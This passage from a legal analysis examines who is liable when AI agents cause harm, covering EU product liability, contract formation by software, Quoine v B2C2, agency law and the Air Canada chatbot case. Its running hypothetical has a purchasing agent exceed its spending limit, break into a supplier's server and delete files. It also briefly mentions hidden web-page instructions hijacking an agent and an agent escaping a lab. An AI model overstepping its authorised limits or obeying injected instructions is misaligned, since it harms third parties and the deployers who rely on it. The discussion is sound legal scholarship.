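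In the running case, the provider is the manufacturer of the agent and the developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then divide it between themselves. If both are outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A company that merely puts its own brand on somebody else's agent also counts as a manufacturer.

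The wholesaler, which only uses the agent, is normally not a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, takes this view of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. This view holds for software that a firm buys, but the definition of "manufacturer" also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If the wholesaler had built its own purchasing agent on a developer's model, it could be strictly liable for that agent even though it never sold a copy. Many companies now build agents this way and may not realise that the definition could include them.

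### When is an AI agent defective?

Strict liability under the directive still requires a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that buys the wrong brand of paper is not defective in this sense, because the test is safety rather than usefulness. A victim also can't prove a defect merely by showing that a better product exists, such as a later model that makes fewer mistakes.

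According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer can't avoid liability by warning of every conceivable side effect. A provider therefore doesn't make an agent safe by telling its customers "this agent may take unintended actions", and the supplier's customer never saw that warning.

The court must also consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. This almost directly answers the 2017 argument that autonomous decisions defeat the existing rules. Read literally, it would make the manufacturer liable for all unexpected behaviour that causes harm, but recitals only help to interpret the articles, and the test in Article 7 is still what safety the public could expect. That test should be easy to apply to an agent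 that breaks into a server while looking for prices, because the public could expect it not to.

In the Law Commission's household robot example, a claim under the directive, unlike one in negligence, would not require the infant's family to show that anyone was careless, because people are plainly entitled to expect a cleaning robot not to injure children.

### Defects that appear after the sale

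Under the general rule, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably arose only after the product reached the market. That defence would be very useful to AI companies, whose systems keep changing. The directive therefore removes it where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates.

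A provider that runs its agent in the cloud almost never loses control in this sense. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has a better argument that it has lost control, because it can't change the copies other people have. Courts will have to decide whether being able to publish a new version counts as control over the old one.

A manufacturer is just as liable to the victim when an outsider exploits a defect in its product. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads. If the agent follows instructions that a safe agent would have ignored, the manufacturer pays the victim in full and can then try to recover the money from the attacker.

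The directive also forbids member states to cap a manufacturer's liability, and no contract can limit it against the injured person. The Parliament's 2017 option of limiting liability in exchange for contributions to a fund would conflict with the present rules wherever they apply. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### Proving the case

The injured person has to prove the same three things as under the 1985 directive, but the companies that built the AI agent hold most of the evidence. The new directive addresses this by giving courts a sequence of powers.

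The claimant first presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them, and can require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. If the defendant does not disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

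The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A purchasing agent that deletes a stranger's files looks similar, although a defendant could reply that there are good reasons for many of the odd steps software takes. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

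Another presumption applies if the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the case after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the damage. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. This would help most when an agent's logs record every action but nobody can explain why the agent took them.

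Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, so the rules lower the burden of proof without reversing it. In practice, a company may struggle to prove that a system wasn't defective if its own engineers can't fully explain it.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with existing scientific and technical knowledge. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. It also covers the whole period in which the manufacturer kept control, so a company that updates its agent for years must keep up with research throughout that time.

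The makers of the household robot would certainly try this defence, because an enormous number of tests had found no defect. They might succeed if the judge described the defect as mistaking this infant for rubbish under these conditions, but they would probably fail if the judge described it as sometimes misidentifying people, since engineers have long known that image recognition makes such errors. The judge's choice of description could therefore decide the case, as it can with foreseeability in negligence.

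The argument is weaker for the provider of the purchasing agent. Anyone who markets an agent after July 2026 does so when the public already knows that agents can break into other companies' systems. That general weakness was known even if the exact route into the supplier's server was new.

Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. If the same agent did the same damage in both countries, only the victim in Finland could be sure of not facing this defence.

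### How far member states have implemented the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith, a law firm, surveyed all 27 member states in late summer. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, and seven had taken only first steps. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain.

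Germany has since joined the states that are ready. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft and no government bill. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that even in Germany the courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

Late implementation matters to victims because an individual generally can't enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A victim may also be able to sue the state for its delay, but for someone who has lost €3,000, that is little better than suing a software company.

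The national laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier for claimants to obtain. The directive does not expressly allow this, so the Court of Justice may have to rule on it.

### Product liability in the United States

According to Gervais and Nay in *The Phantom Agent*, American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service. Strict product liability was therefore largely unavailable, and claimants had to prove that a human had been negligent. In recent AI cases, courts have begun to ask whether a system's design made it unsafe.

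The best-known example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. In July 2025, as Gervais and Nay record, the court refused to certify an early appeal. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the case will not produce a verdict or a ruling from a higher court.

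*Garcia* is a weak precedent because it is one trial judge's decision at an early stage of the case, and other courts are free to disagree. But its reasoning applies more easily to an AI agent than to a chatbot. A company can argue that a chatbot's words are speech, but it could not plausibly say the same of an agent damaging a server.

American law could also help the supplier where the EU directive does not. Strict product liability in the United States usually covers damage to a business's property, other than the defective product itself. If a court accepted that the agent was a product and that harm to a server was property damage, the supplier could claim for its €2 million loss without proving negligence. This advantage is smaller in the many states that require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which comes close to proving that the manufacturer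 should have been more careful.

### The three losses in the running case

Suppose that the purchasing agent reached the EU market after 9 December 2026 and that the country concerned has implemented the directive. The victims would then have very different claims:

| Loss | Strict liability of the provider and developer | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for €400,000 | None, because the loss is purely financial | Mainly a matter of contract law |
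| Server damage of €2 million | None, because the claimant is a company | Negligence, against any of the three companies |
| Private files, €3,000 to restore | Yes, if the customer is an individual who did not use the files for work | Negligence, but probably too expensive to pursue |

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, with exceptions for business use. The customer's claim qualifies because the loss includes the cost of restoring deleted files. If the customer had a free backup, there would be no financial loss to compensate.

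An individual can claim for a laptop used partly for work, but not for data used even partly for work. If the customer is a photographer who kept wedding commissions and family pictures on the supplier's server, the claim covers only the family pictures.

The size of the claim is now less of an obstacle because, as Januschewsky points out, the new rules no longer exclude the first €500 of property damage. The customer could sue the provider or the developer, ask for the agent's logs, and rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions. An organisation could also bring the claim on behalf of many customers if national law allows it. Without a group claim, €3,000 may still be too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

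The supplier's €2 million claim fails under the directive because the supplier is a company. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the supplier's server is presumably used only for business. A self-employed person who owned the same server and used it the same way would therefore have no claim either.

The supplier could still bring other claims under national law, arguing that the wholesaler gave the agent too much access, that the provider failed to build in effective limits, or that the developer released a model with a known tendency to break into systems. The claim against the provider looks strongest, since the provider could have blocked such behaviour for every customer at once. But the supplier would have to prove carelessness without the help of the directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions, and the defendants would ask why the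 supplier's server was so easy to enter. The supplier would probably also have to prove that its loss came from damage to property, because many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

The directive also provides no remedy for a deployer that loses money through its own agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which makes the client bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Contract and consumer law determine whether such terms are valid.

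### How much of the liability gap survives

For individuals who are injured or lose property or private data, the new directive has closed most of the gap the Parliament described in 2017, at least where states have implemented it. The main exception is a defect that nobody could have discovered. A victim also gets nothing if the manufacturer is insolvent or if nobody can trace the agent to a person, but neither problem depends on the agent being autonomous.

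Harm done during testing is a more serious omission. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service, so the directive may not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory before its release, even if it wipes an individual's family photographs. The victim would then have to prove negligence, and the company could answer that it was testing the agent to find such faults. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate about this kind of harm.

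Businesses like the supplier face the largest remaining gap, but autonomy is only part of the reason. The directive also doesn't cover a company whose office burns down because of a faulty kettle. The EU chose to protect individuals and leave businesses to rely on insurance, contracts and claims based on fault. By the Law Commission's standard, the gap calls for reform only if it defeats the purposes of liability. It may, because a business outside the contract can't negotiate over the risk, and the companies that could prevent the break-in may never pay for it.

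AI makes fault much harder to prove. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped businesses as well as individuals with this by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove the carelessness. The directive's disclosure rules covered only "high-risk" systems, which probably do not include purchasing agents, so the supplier might have gained the presumption without getting the logs. Extending the product directive's rules on evidence to business claims would help the supplier more, and neither reform would require making the agent a legal person.

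Members of the European Parliament remain divided. Stanciuc reports that in a debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But that Act, like the older safety rules on robots, does not entitle the supplier to compensation for its server.

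## When is someone bound by a contract that their AI agent made?

In the running case, the seller's complaint concerns a contract rather than damaged property. The seller wants the wholesaler to keep to a €400,000 deal that the wholesaler's AI agent signed. The wholesaler will reply that it had told the agent to spend no more than €50,000, and that nobody at the firm saw the deal.

Under existing law, the seller usually has the better case. Courts and legislatures mostly treat contracting software as a means of communication, like a telephone, so whoever uses it is bound by what it sends (the instrument theory). A rival theory borrows from the law on human legal agents and would bind the wholesaler only if the wholesaler had given the agent authority to make the contract, or had appeared to.

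### Software as a means of communication

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, each showing an intention to be bound. The law does not recognise software as having intentions. Under the instrument theory, the intention comes from a person's earlier decision to set up the software and put it to use.

Long before AI agents existed, English judges reasoned that people could be bound by contracts made through their machines without their knowledge. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, Lord Denning held that the owner of a car park's ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. The motorist accepts by paying, even if nobody at the car park knows that the motorist has arrived. In 2007 the English High Court took a similar view of insurers whose shared software quoted prices and issued policies, finding that a policy bound the insurer even while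 the insurer was unaware of it.

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law for the states. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14 covers contracts made by software. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions; contracts*), two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a human.

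The drafters regarded such a program as a tool with no will of its own, and they found the necessary intention in its programming and use. But they also foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and write its own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adapt the Act if that happened.

The federal E-SIGN Act, in title 15 of the U.S. Code (2010), has a matching rule for interstate and foreign commerce that also applies in New York. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because software helped to make it, provided that the law attributes the software's action to the person to be bound. That attribution has to come from some other rule, so the wholesaler can still make its main argument.

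Section 14 removes one objection, that no human reviewed the deal, and leaves the rest of contract law in place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* therefore concludes only that purchases by AI shopping agents can be valid.

The Act lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with someone else's software. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a shop's software can cancel if the software gave no chance to correct the error, and if they report it promptly and have not benefited from the order. The rule doesn't cover errors made by a person's own software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a Washington Post columnist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. He could not have used this rule, because the agent made the error.

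They also cite a case about Air Canada, whose website chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal relied on the rules about careless misinformation, so its decision supports the instrument theory only indirectly. Many such errors never reach a court. For example, when one American entrepreneur's AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, the entrepreneur honoured them.

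### The UN model law and unexpected output

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals directly with unpredictable software. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the text in July 2024 and later published it with a guide. A model law is a template that has no legal force until a state enacts it.

The text covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as most AI agents do. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the running case, these factors suggest that the wholesaler is the user, even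 though the provider runs the software.

Article 8 makes an exception to this rule. The seller could not rely on the agent's action if the wholesaler showed that it "could not reasonably have expected" the action and that the seller knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler did not expect it.

Article 8 is optional because the commission thought that existing rules on mistake might already be sufficient and that a special rule could interfere with them. The article may also protect deployers less over time, because as more cases of AI agents ignoring their budgets become known, it becomes harder for a deployer to say that it could not have expected this.

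The European Commission has considered building on the model law. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, the Commission's other options included non-binding recommendations and voluntary contract terms, and it expected an external study in 2026.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known judgment on a bad bargain between computers is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the orders that kept the market supplied. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders for ether, a cryptocurrency priced there in bitcoin, and the existing orders ran down over six days.

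The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. By then the best offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The computers made 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because completed trades were irreversible under the exchange's terms. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake.

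In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The case therefore depended partly on what B2C2 knew, and nobody there knew about the trades when they took place.

Four of the five judges looked to the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written most of the software. The program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so its behaviour followed from his choices. The judges asked whether, when he set the price, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that mistake. They also considered anything he learned afterwards, up to the time of the trades. Otherwise, a trader could notice a fault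 in the market, leave the program running to profit from it, and plead that he had been innocent when he wrote the code.

Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the fallback price was mainly meant to keep the software running when data failed. The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. They refused to ask what the parties would have agreed face to face, because the parties had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms.

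Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought that this test required unrealistic foresight, since a programmer would have to foresee the particular error or believe that no sane trade could ever happen at that price. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what the computers had done. B2C2 itself had recognised that something was wrong, since Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have allowed the trades to be undone, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or any third party.

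The majority's rule suits exchanges, where traders need to know that a completed trade will stand and the operator can write its own rules for cancelling bad ones. It's less suited to ordinary purchases, where the parties often have no such rules. Mance's approach gives the fairer result on these facts, but unless courts confined it to errors as obvious as this one, traders could use it to reopen bargains that merely turned out badly.

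### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority's test was workable because one man had chosen the price. Suppose instead that B2C2 had used an AI agent built on a large language model, and that the agent had offered ether at 10 bitcoin. The developer's engineers would have trained the model without thinking about the price of ether, the provider would have written general instructions for trading, and B2C2 would have told the agent to make a profit. None of them would have considered that price, so a court applying the test to such agents would almost never find that anyone knew of a mistake.

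The trial judge in *Quoine* left open whose mental state counts when a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own" makes a contract and no human is involved at the time. He expected the law to develop, particularly for such computers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the judgment's consequences, calls this question the "Knowledge Issue". UNCITRAL considered a rule on state of mind but left the matter to judges.

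A court could consider what the deployer knew, since the deployer gave the instructions and could watch the agent work. But a deployer could then reduce its legal risk by never reading its agent's logs. Singapore law already treats wilful blindness as knowledge, which would cover the worst cases but not ordinary inattention.

A court could also treat what the agent recorded as something the deployer knew. If the agent logs that a customer has probably mistyped a price but accepts the order anyway, the deployer would have little ground to object when the court undoes the deal. Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to a company in this way. But an agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted, and some agents may leave none. Mance's question about the reasonable trader does not depend on what anyone actually knew, so it is the more practical test for AI agents, though a less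 predictable one.

In the running case the wholesaler is the mistaken party, so the outcome depends on the seller's knowledge. If a salesperson read the order, a court can ask what that person thought. The Knowledge Issue arises only if the seller also left the deal to an AI agent.

### Actual and apparent authority

Samir Chopra and Laurence White set out the main alternative in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. They would treat a program that makes contracts as a legal agent and its user as the principal, without making the program a legal person. The user would then be bound only by contracts that the program had authority to make.

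Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, expressly or by implication. If a bakery sends a buyer to purchase up to €50,000 of flour, the buyer may also arrange delivery, because the job requires it. The buyer has no actual authority to spend €400,000.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal's words or conduct lead the other party to reasonably believe. Suppose the bakery has introduced the buyer to a mill as its head of purchasing and has always paid for his orders. If he then exceeds a limit the mill didn't know about, the bakery is still bound, because its own conduct led the mill to reasonably believe that he could make the deal. His own assurance that he had authority would not have been enough.

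Under the instrument theory, the wholesaler's instructions do not affect whether there is a contract. Under the authority theory, they matter if the seller knew of them, or if nothing the wholesaler did suggested that the agent could exceed them. It may still be hard to say what a purchasing program appears to be allowed to do. Merchants have a fair idea of what a head of purchasing can sign, but no comparable custom exists yet for AI agents.

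Software doesn't fit the present legal definition of an agent because it can't consent. As Kolt notes, the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of the common law, describes agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent. Someone who favors treating software as an agent could answer that Roman slaves made contracts for their owners, although the law classed slaves as things, and that a legislature could give software the same power.

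A more practical objection is that the authority theory protects the wholesaler partly at the seller's expense. A human legal agent who exceeds his authority can usually be made to compensate an outsider who relied on that authority. Because an AI agent can't be made to pay, a seller who dealt in good faith with one that lacked authority would recover nothing from it.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the wholesaler discovers the €400,000 order and starts selling the stock, it will have to pay. The American Arbitration Association has warned, according to the trade news site Forkast, that companies could inadvertently ratify deals outside their AI agents' intended limits. The risk is greatest where other software accepts and resells the goods before any employee notices. Ratification normally requires the principal to know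 the important facts, so a court would have to decide whether a company knows what only its software has recorded.

### The €400,000 contract

The result depends heavily on whether the agent ordered eight times as much stock as the wholesaler wanted at the usual price, or the right amount at eight times the usual price. In the second case, the wholesaler would owe €400,000 for goods worth €50,000.

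| Rule | Is the wholesaler bound if the agent bought too much? | Is it bound if the agent paid eight times the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument theory with no exception | Yes | Yes |
| Law of mistake, on the *Quoine* majority's reasoning | Yes | Probably |
| Law of mistake, on Mance's reasoning | Yes | Probably not |
| Article 8 of the UN model law | Yes, unless the seller should have noticed | No, if the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected it |
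| Authority theory | Only if its own conduct suggested such authority | Probably not |

A large order at the usual price gives most sellers no reason for suspicion, since wholesalers buy in bulk. But if this wholesaler had used the same agent for twenty earlier orders and none had exceeded €45,000, the seller should perhaps have asked about this one. Under the authority theory or Article 8, this history could release the wholesaler from the contract.

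The law of mistake gives the wholesaler little help. A wrong price can be a mistake about a term. In an earlier Singapore case, customers who knowingly took advantage of a website that listed S$3,854 printers at S$66 could not enforce their orders. The wholesaler instead wrongly believed that its agent would obey the limit, which resembles the belief of Quoine's customers that the exchange would not fail. The majority in Quoine treated the customers' belief as a false assumption about the circumstances, which does not make a contract void.

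On this reasoning, even a seller who knew about the limit might be able to enforce the contract. The majority in *Quoine* relied on an English shipping case in which a company settled a claim for too little because it had the wrong date for the unloading of a ship. The other side noticed and kept quiet, and the settlement stood. The wholesaler could reply that everyone in *Quoine* agreed the trading programs had worked as designed, whereas its own agent had disobeyed. The distinction is fair, and a judge would probably be reluctant to reward a seller who knew. The authority theory leads more directly to a ruling against that seller, because a seller who knows the limit cannot reasonably believe that the agent may exceed it.

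### How much money moves, and who could have saved it

A wholesaler that is bound by the contract does not always have to pay the full €400,000. Under English and American law, a buyer that refuses the goods before delivery usually owes only the seller's actual loss. If the agent ordered too much at the usual price, the seller can sell the stock to somebody else, at a cost of, say, €30,000. The wholesaler bears that cost if the contract binds it; otherwise the seller does. If the wholesaler notices the mistake only after delivery, it owes the full price and has to dispose of stock it can't use, perhaps at a loss of €120,000. German law generally lets the seller insist on payment in exchange for the goods, even if the buyer no longer wants them.

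If the agent paid eight times the usual price, the seller has a much larger claim of €350,000, the difference between the contract price and the value of the goods. Almost all of this is a windfall, so the choice of theory matters most when the seller had the clearest warning.

The wholesaler could easily have prevented either loss by capping the agent's power to sign, and a single cap would have covered orders to every seller. A seller cannot see another firm's instructions and cannot reasonably call to confirm every order. It therefore makes sense for the wholesaler to bear the loss when an order looks normal, as it does under the instrument theory.

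A seller who receives an order that looks absurd could check it with a telephone call costing a few euros. If the seller could enforce the contract regardless, it would have a good reason not to call, and it might even design its website to lead AI agents into overpaying. Fraud rules would cover outright lies, but they are less useful against a page that merely steers software towards a bad choice. Article 8 and the authority theory give the seller a reason to check, while leaving the wholesaler responsible for orders that nobody outside the firm could have questioned.

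The parties can also prevent the problem. Desai and Riedl, who oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents, prefer technical limits, such as those built into APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. An ordering system could reject any purchase above the wholesaler's limit before a contract exists. The wholesaler may not want to tell a seller that its limit is €50,000, since the seller could then price an offer just below that. Its own system could instead approve or reject each proposed order without revealing the figure.

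A framework contract could make such a check a condition of any binding order. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not approved the terms as of the May 2026 draft. Such terms would help firms that trade with each other regularly, but an AI agent that finds a new supplier online may reach a deal before anyone has agreed to them.

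## Does agency law make anyone answer for the wrongs of an AI agent?

The supplier with the damaged server has no contract to enforce. It wants €2 million in compensation for a wrong, and agency law has separate rules for wrongs. Under one of them, vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrongs at work. If this rule covered AI agents, the supplier could claim from the wholesaler without proving the wholesaler was careless.

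Agency law does not currently cover AI agents, because software cannot be a legal agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency requires both the principal and the legal agent to be persons, meaning individuals, organisations, governments or other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. Kolt quotes its commentary: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the same conclusion for England and Wales.

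Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the Restatement cites only one article for its position and none of the earlier scholars who disagreed. But the Restatement defines a person by legal capacity, not intelligence, so a much more capable model would still be an instrument until a court or legislature changed the rule.

Gervais and Nay think the law can avoid this obstacle. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate three matters that debates about AI personhood often confuse: status (whether something is a legal person), attribution (to whom the law assigns an act or intention) and governance (liability, regulation and insurance). A court can attribute an AI agent's conduct to a company without making the agent a legal person. Roman law did something similar with slaves. If a slave stole or damaged property, the owner had to pay the victim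 or hand over the slave.

The separation is useful, but Gervais and Nay go too far in saying that existing doctrines, including employers' liability, already attribute the acts of software to those who use it. That is largely true for contracts, because statutes provide for it. No comparable statute makes a careful company liable for its software's wrongs, and a court that held the company liable would be extending the law by analogy.

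### What the analogy would add

The best argument for the extension is that the present rule rewards companies for replacing people. If the wholesaler employed a human buyer who broke into the supplier's server to compare prices, it would probably have to pay. If it replaces the buyer with an AI agent, it saves a salary and avoids that liability. Ayres and Balkin (2024) object to this kind of result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, arguing that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

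The usual reasons for employers' liability also seem to apply. The employer profits from the work, can insure against accidents, and usually has more money than the employee, and an AI agent has none. But an employer can also train its staff, while the wholesaler cannot retrain a model that belongs to another company. These reasons support making some company pay for the agent's wrongs, but they don't show that it should be the deployer.

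Agency law also limits whose wrongs a principal must pay for. A firm generally pays for the careless driving of its employed driver, but not for that of a taxi driver it hires for one trip, because the taxi driver is an independent contractor who decides how to do the work. The difference depends largely on control. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Under Delvaux's first draft for the European Parliament, operators could have avoided liability in the same way.

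Oliver's warning is serious but not decisive, because in American law the right to control the work is enough to make someone an employer, even if they never use it. The wholesaler has this kind of right as long as it can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off. A statute could avoid the difficulty by basing liability on the decision to deploy an agent, however much control the deployer keeps.

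### Can software commit a wrong?

Vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by the employee. If a delivery driver skids on ice that no careful driver would have noticed and injures a cyclist, the driver has committed no wrong, and his employer owes the cyclist nothing. Software owes no legal duties, so it cannot breach one. A court that treated an AI agent like an employee would have to ask whether what the agent did would have been wrongful if a person had done it.

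Some wrongs depend on what a person intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin note that courts already deal with defendants whose minds they cannot examine, including companies, by ascribing an intention to them or by measuring their conduct against an external standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require proof that a human acted knowingly or recklessly, they would have courts ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

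Ayres and Balkin justify the difference by pointing to the purpose of the stricter tests. American law makes it hard for a public figure to win a defamation case, for example, because the fear of being sued would otherwise stop people from saying valuable things. They argue that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That is true, but a company that fears lawsuits may restrict what its program can say, and its users would notice. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not normally change the standard. They describe existing doctrine fairly, although courts developed it for human speakers.

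Their proposal also contains two different rules. They compare the users of AI to principals, who must pay for a legal agent's wrongs even if they were careful themselves. But for false statements by a language model, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist, treat the model as a badly designed product, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. The supplier would much prefer the first rule, because the second would require it to prove that one of the companies was careless, as it must today.

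If a court did judge the agent's own conduct, the obvious standard would be a competent human doing the same job. This works well for the break-in, since a human buyer who knowingly got around a password would clearly have done wrong, but less well for things no human could do. If the agent had crashed the server by sending 5,000 requests a second to a public price list, a court would have to ask what rate a careful programmer would have allowed.

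Another possible standard is the conduct of a reasonable AI agent. That standard could be stricter where software outperforms people, for example at noticing a contradiction in a 3,000-page catalogue. It could also be far too lenient, because if most agents on the market occasionally broke into servers, doing so might count as normal. A court could prevent this by using the human standard as a minimum.

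The Restatement expects a legal agent to show the care and competence normal in similar circumstances, taking account of any special skills. By analogy, a specialised purchasing agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent buying stock. Kolt fears that wealthy developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that build them less safely. The risk seems small if customers also pay more for a specialist, and a court could remove it by basing the standard on the task rather than on how the provider markets the agent.

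*Operational Agency* proposes a way to gather the evidence. A court would examine how the system pursued its goal in place of intention, what it predicted in place of foresight, and its safety features in place of care. This is meant to trace the harm to human choices, so the agent never becomes a defendant. In the running case, a log showing that the agent recognised a login page and searched for a way past it would be strong evidence. Without such a log, a court would have to guess the intention from the damage.

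### The Air Canada chatbot

The tribunal did not decide the dispute about Air Canada's chatbot on the ground of vicarious liability, although it looks like that kind of case. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to attend his grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Business Law Today reports that Air Canada admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the page with the correct policy. The airline refused the refund.

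Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Kelvin Low picked out the "remarkable submission" passage in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email discussion among private-law scholars.

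*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Because the airline was liable for its own carelessness, the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be careless, or whether a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would also be liable.

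Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier cases concerned tools that people had programmed in advance. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind any court. It helps the supplier in one respect, since a company is unlikely to persuade a judge by blaming its own software. But Moffatt was a customer who relied on the airline's website, and the supplier did not choose to deal with the wholesaler's agent.

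### Loyalty, obedience and engineering

A legal agent also owes duties to the principal. It must act loyally, follow lawful instructions, take care and disclose relevant facts. An estate agent, for example, may not secretly take a commission from the buyer while acting for the seller. A person who breaks these duties can lose their job, fee and reputation, and may have to pay compensation.

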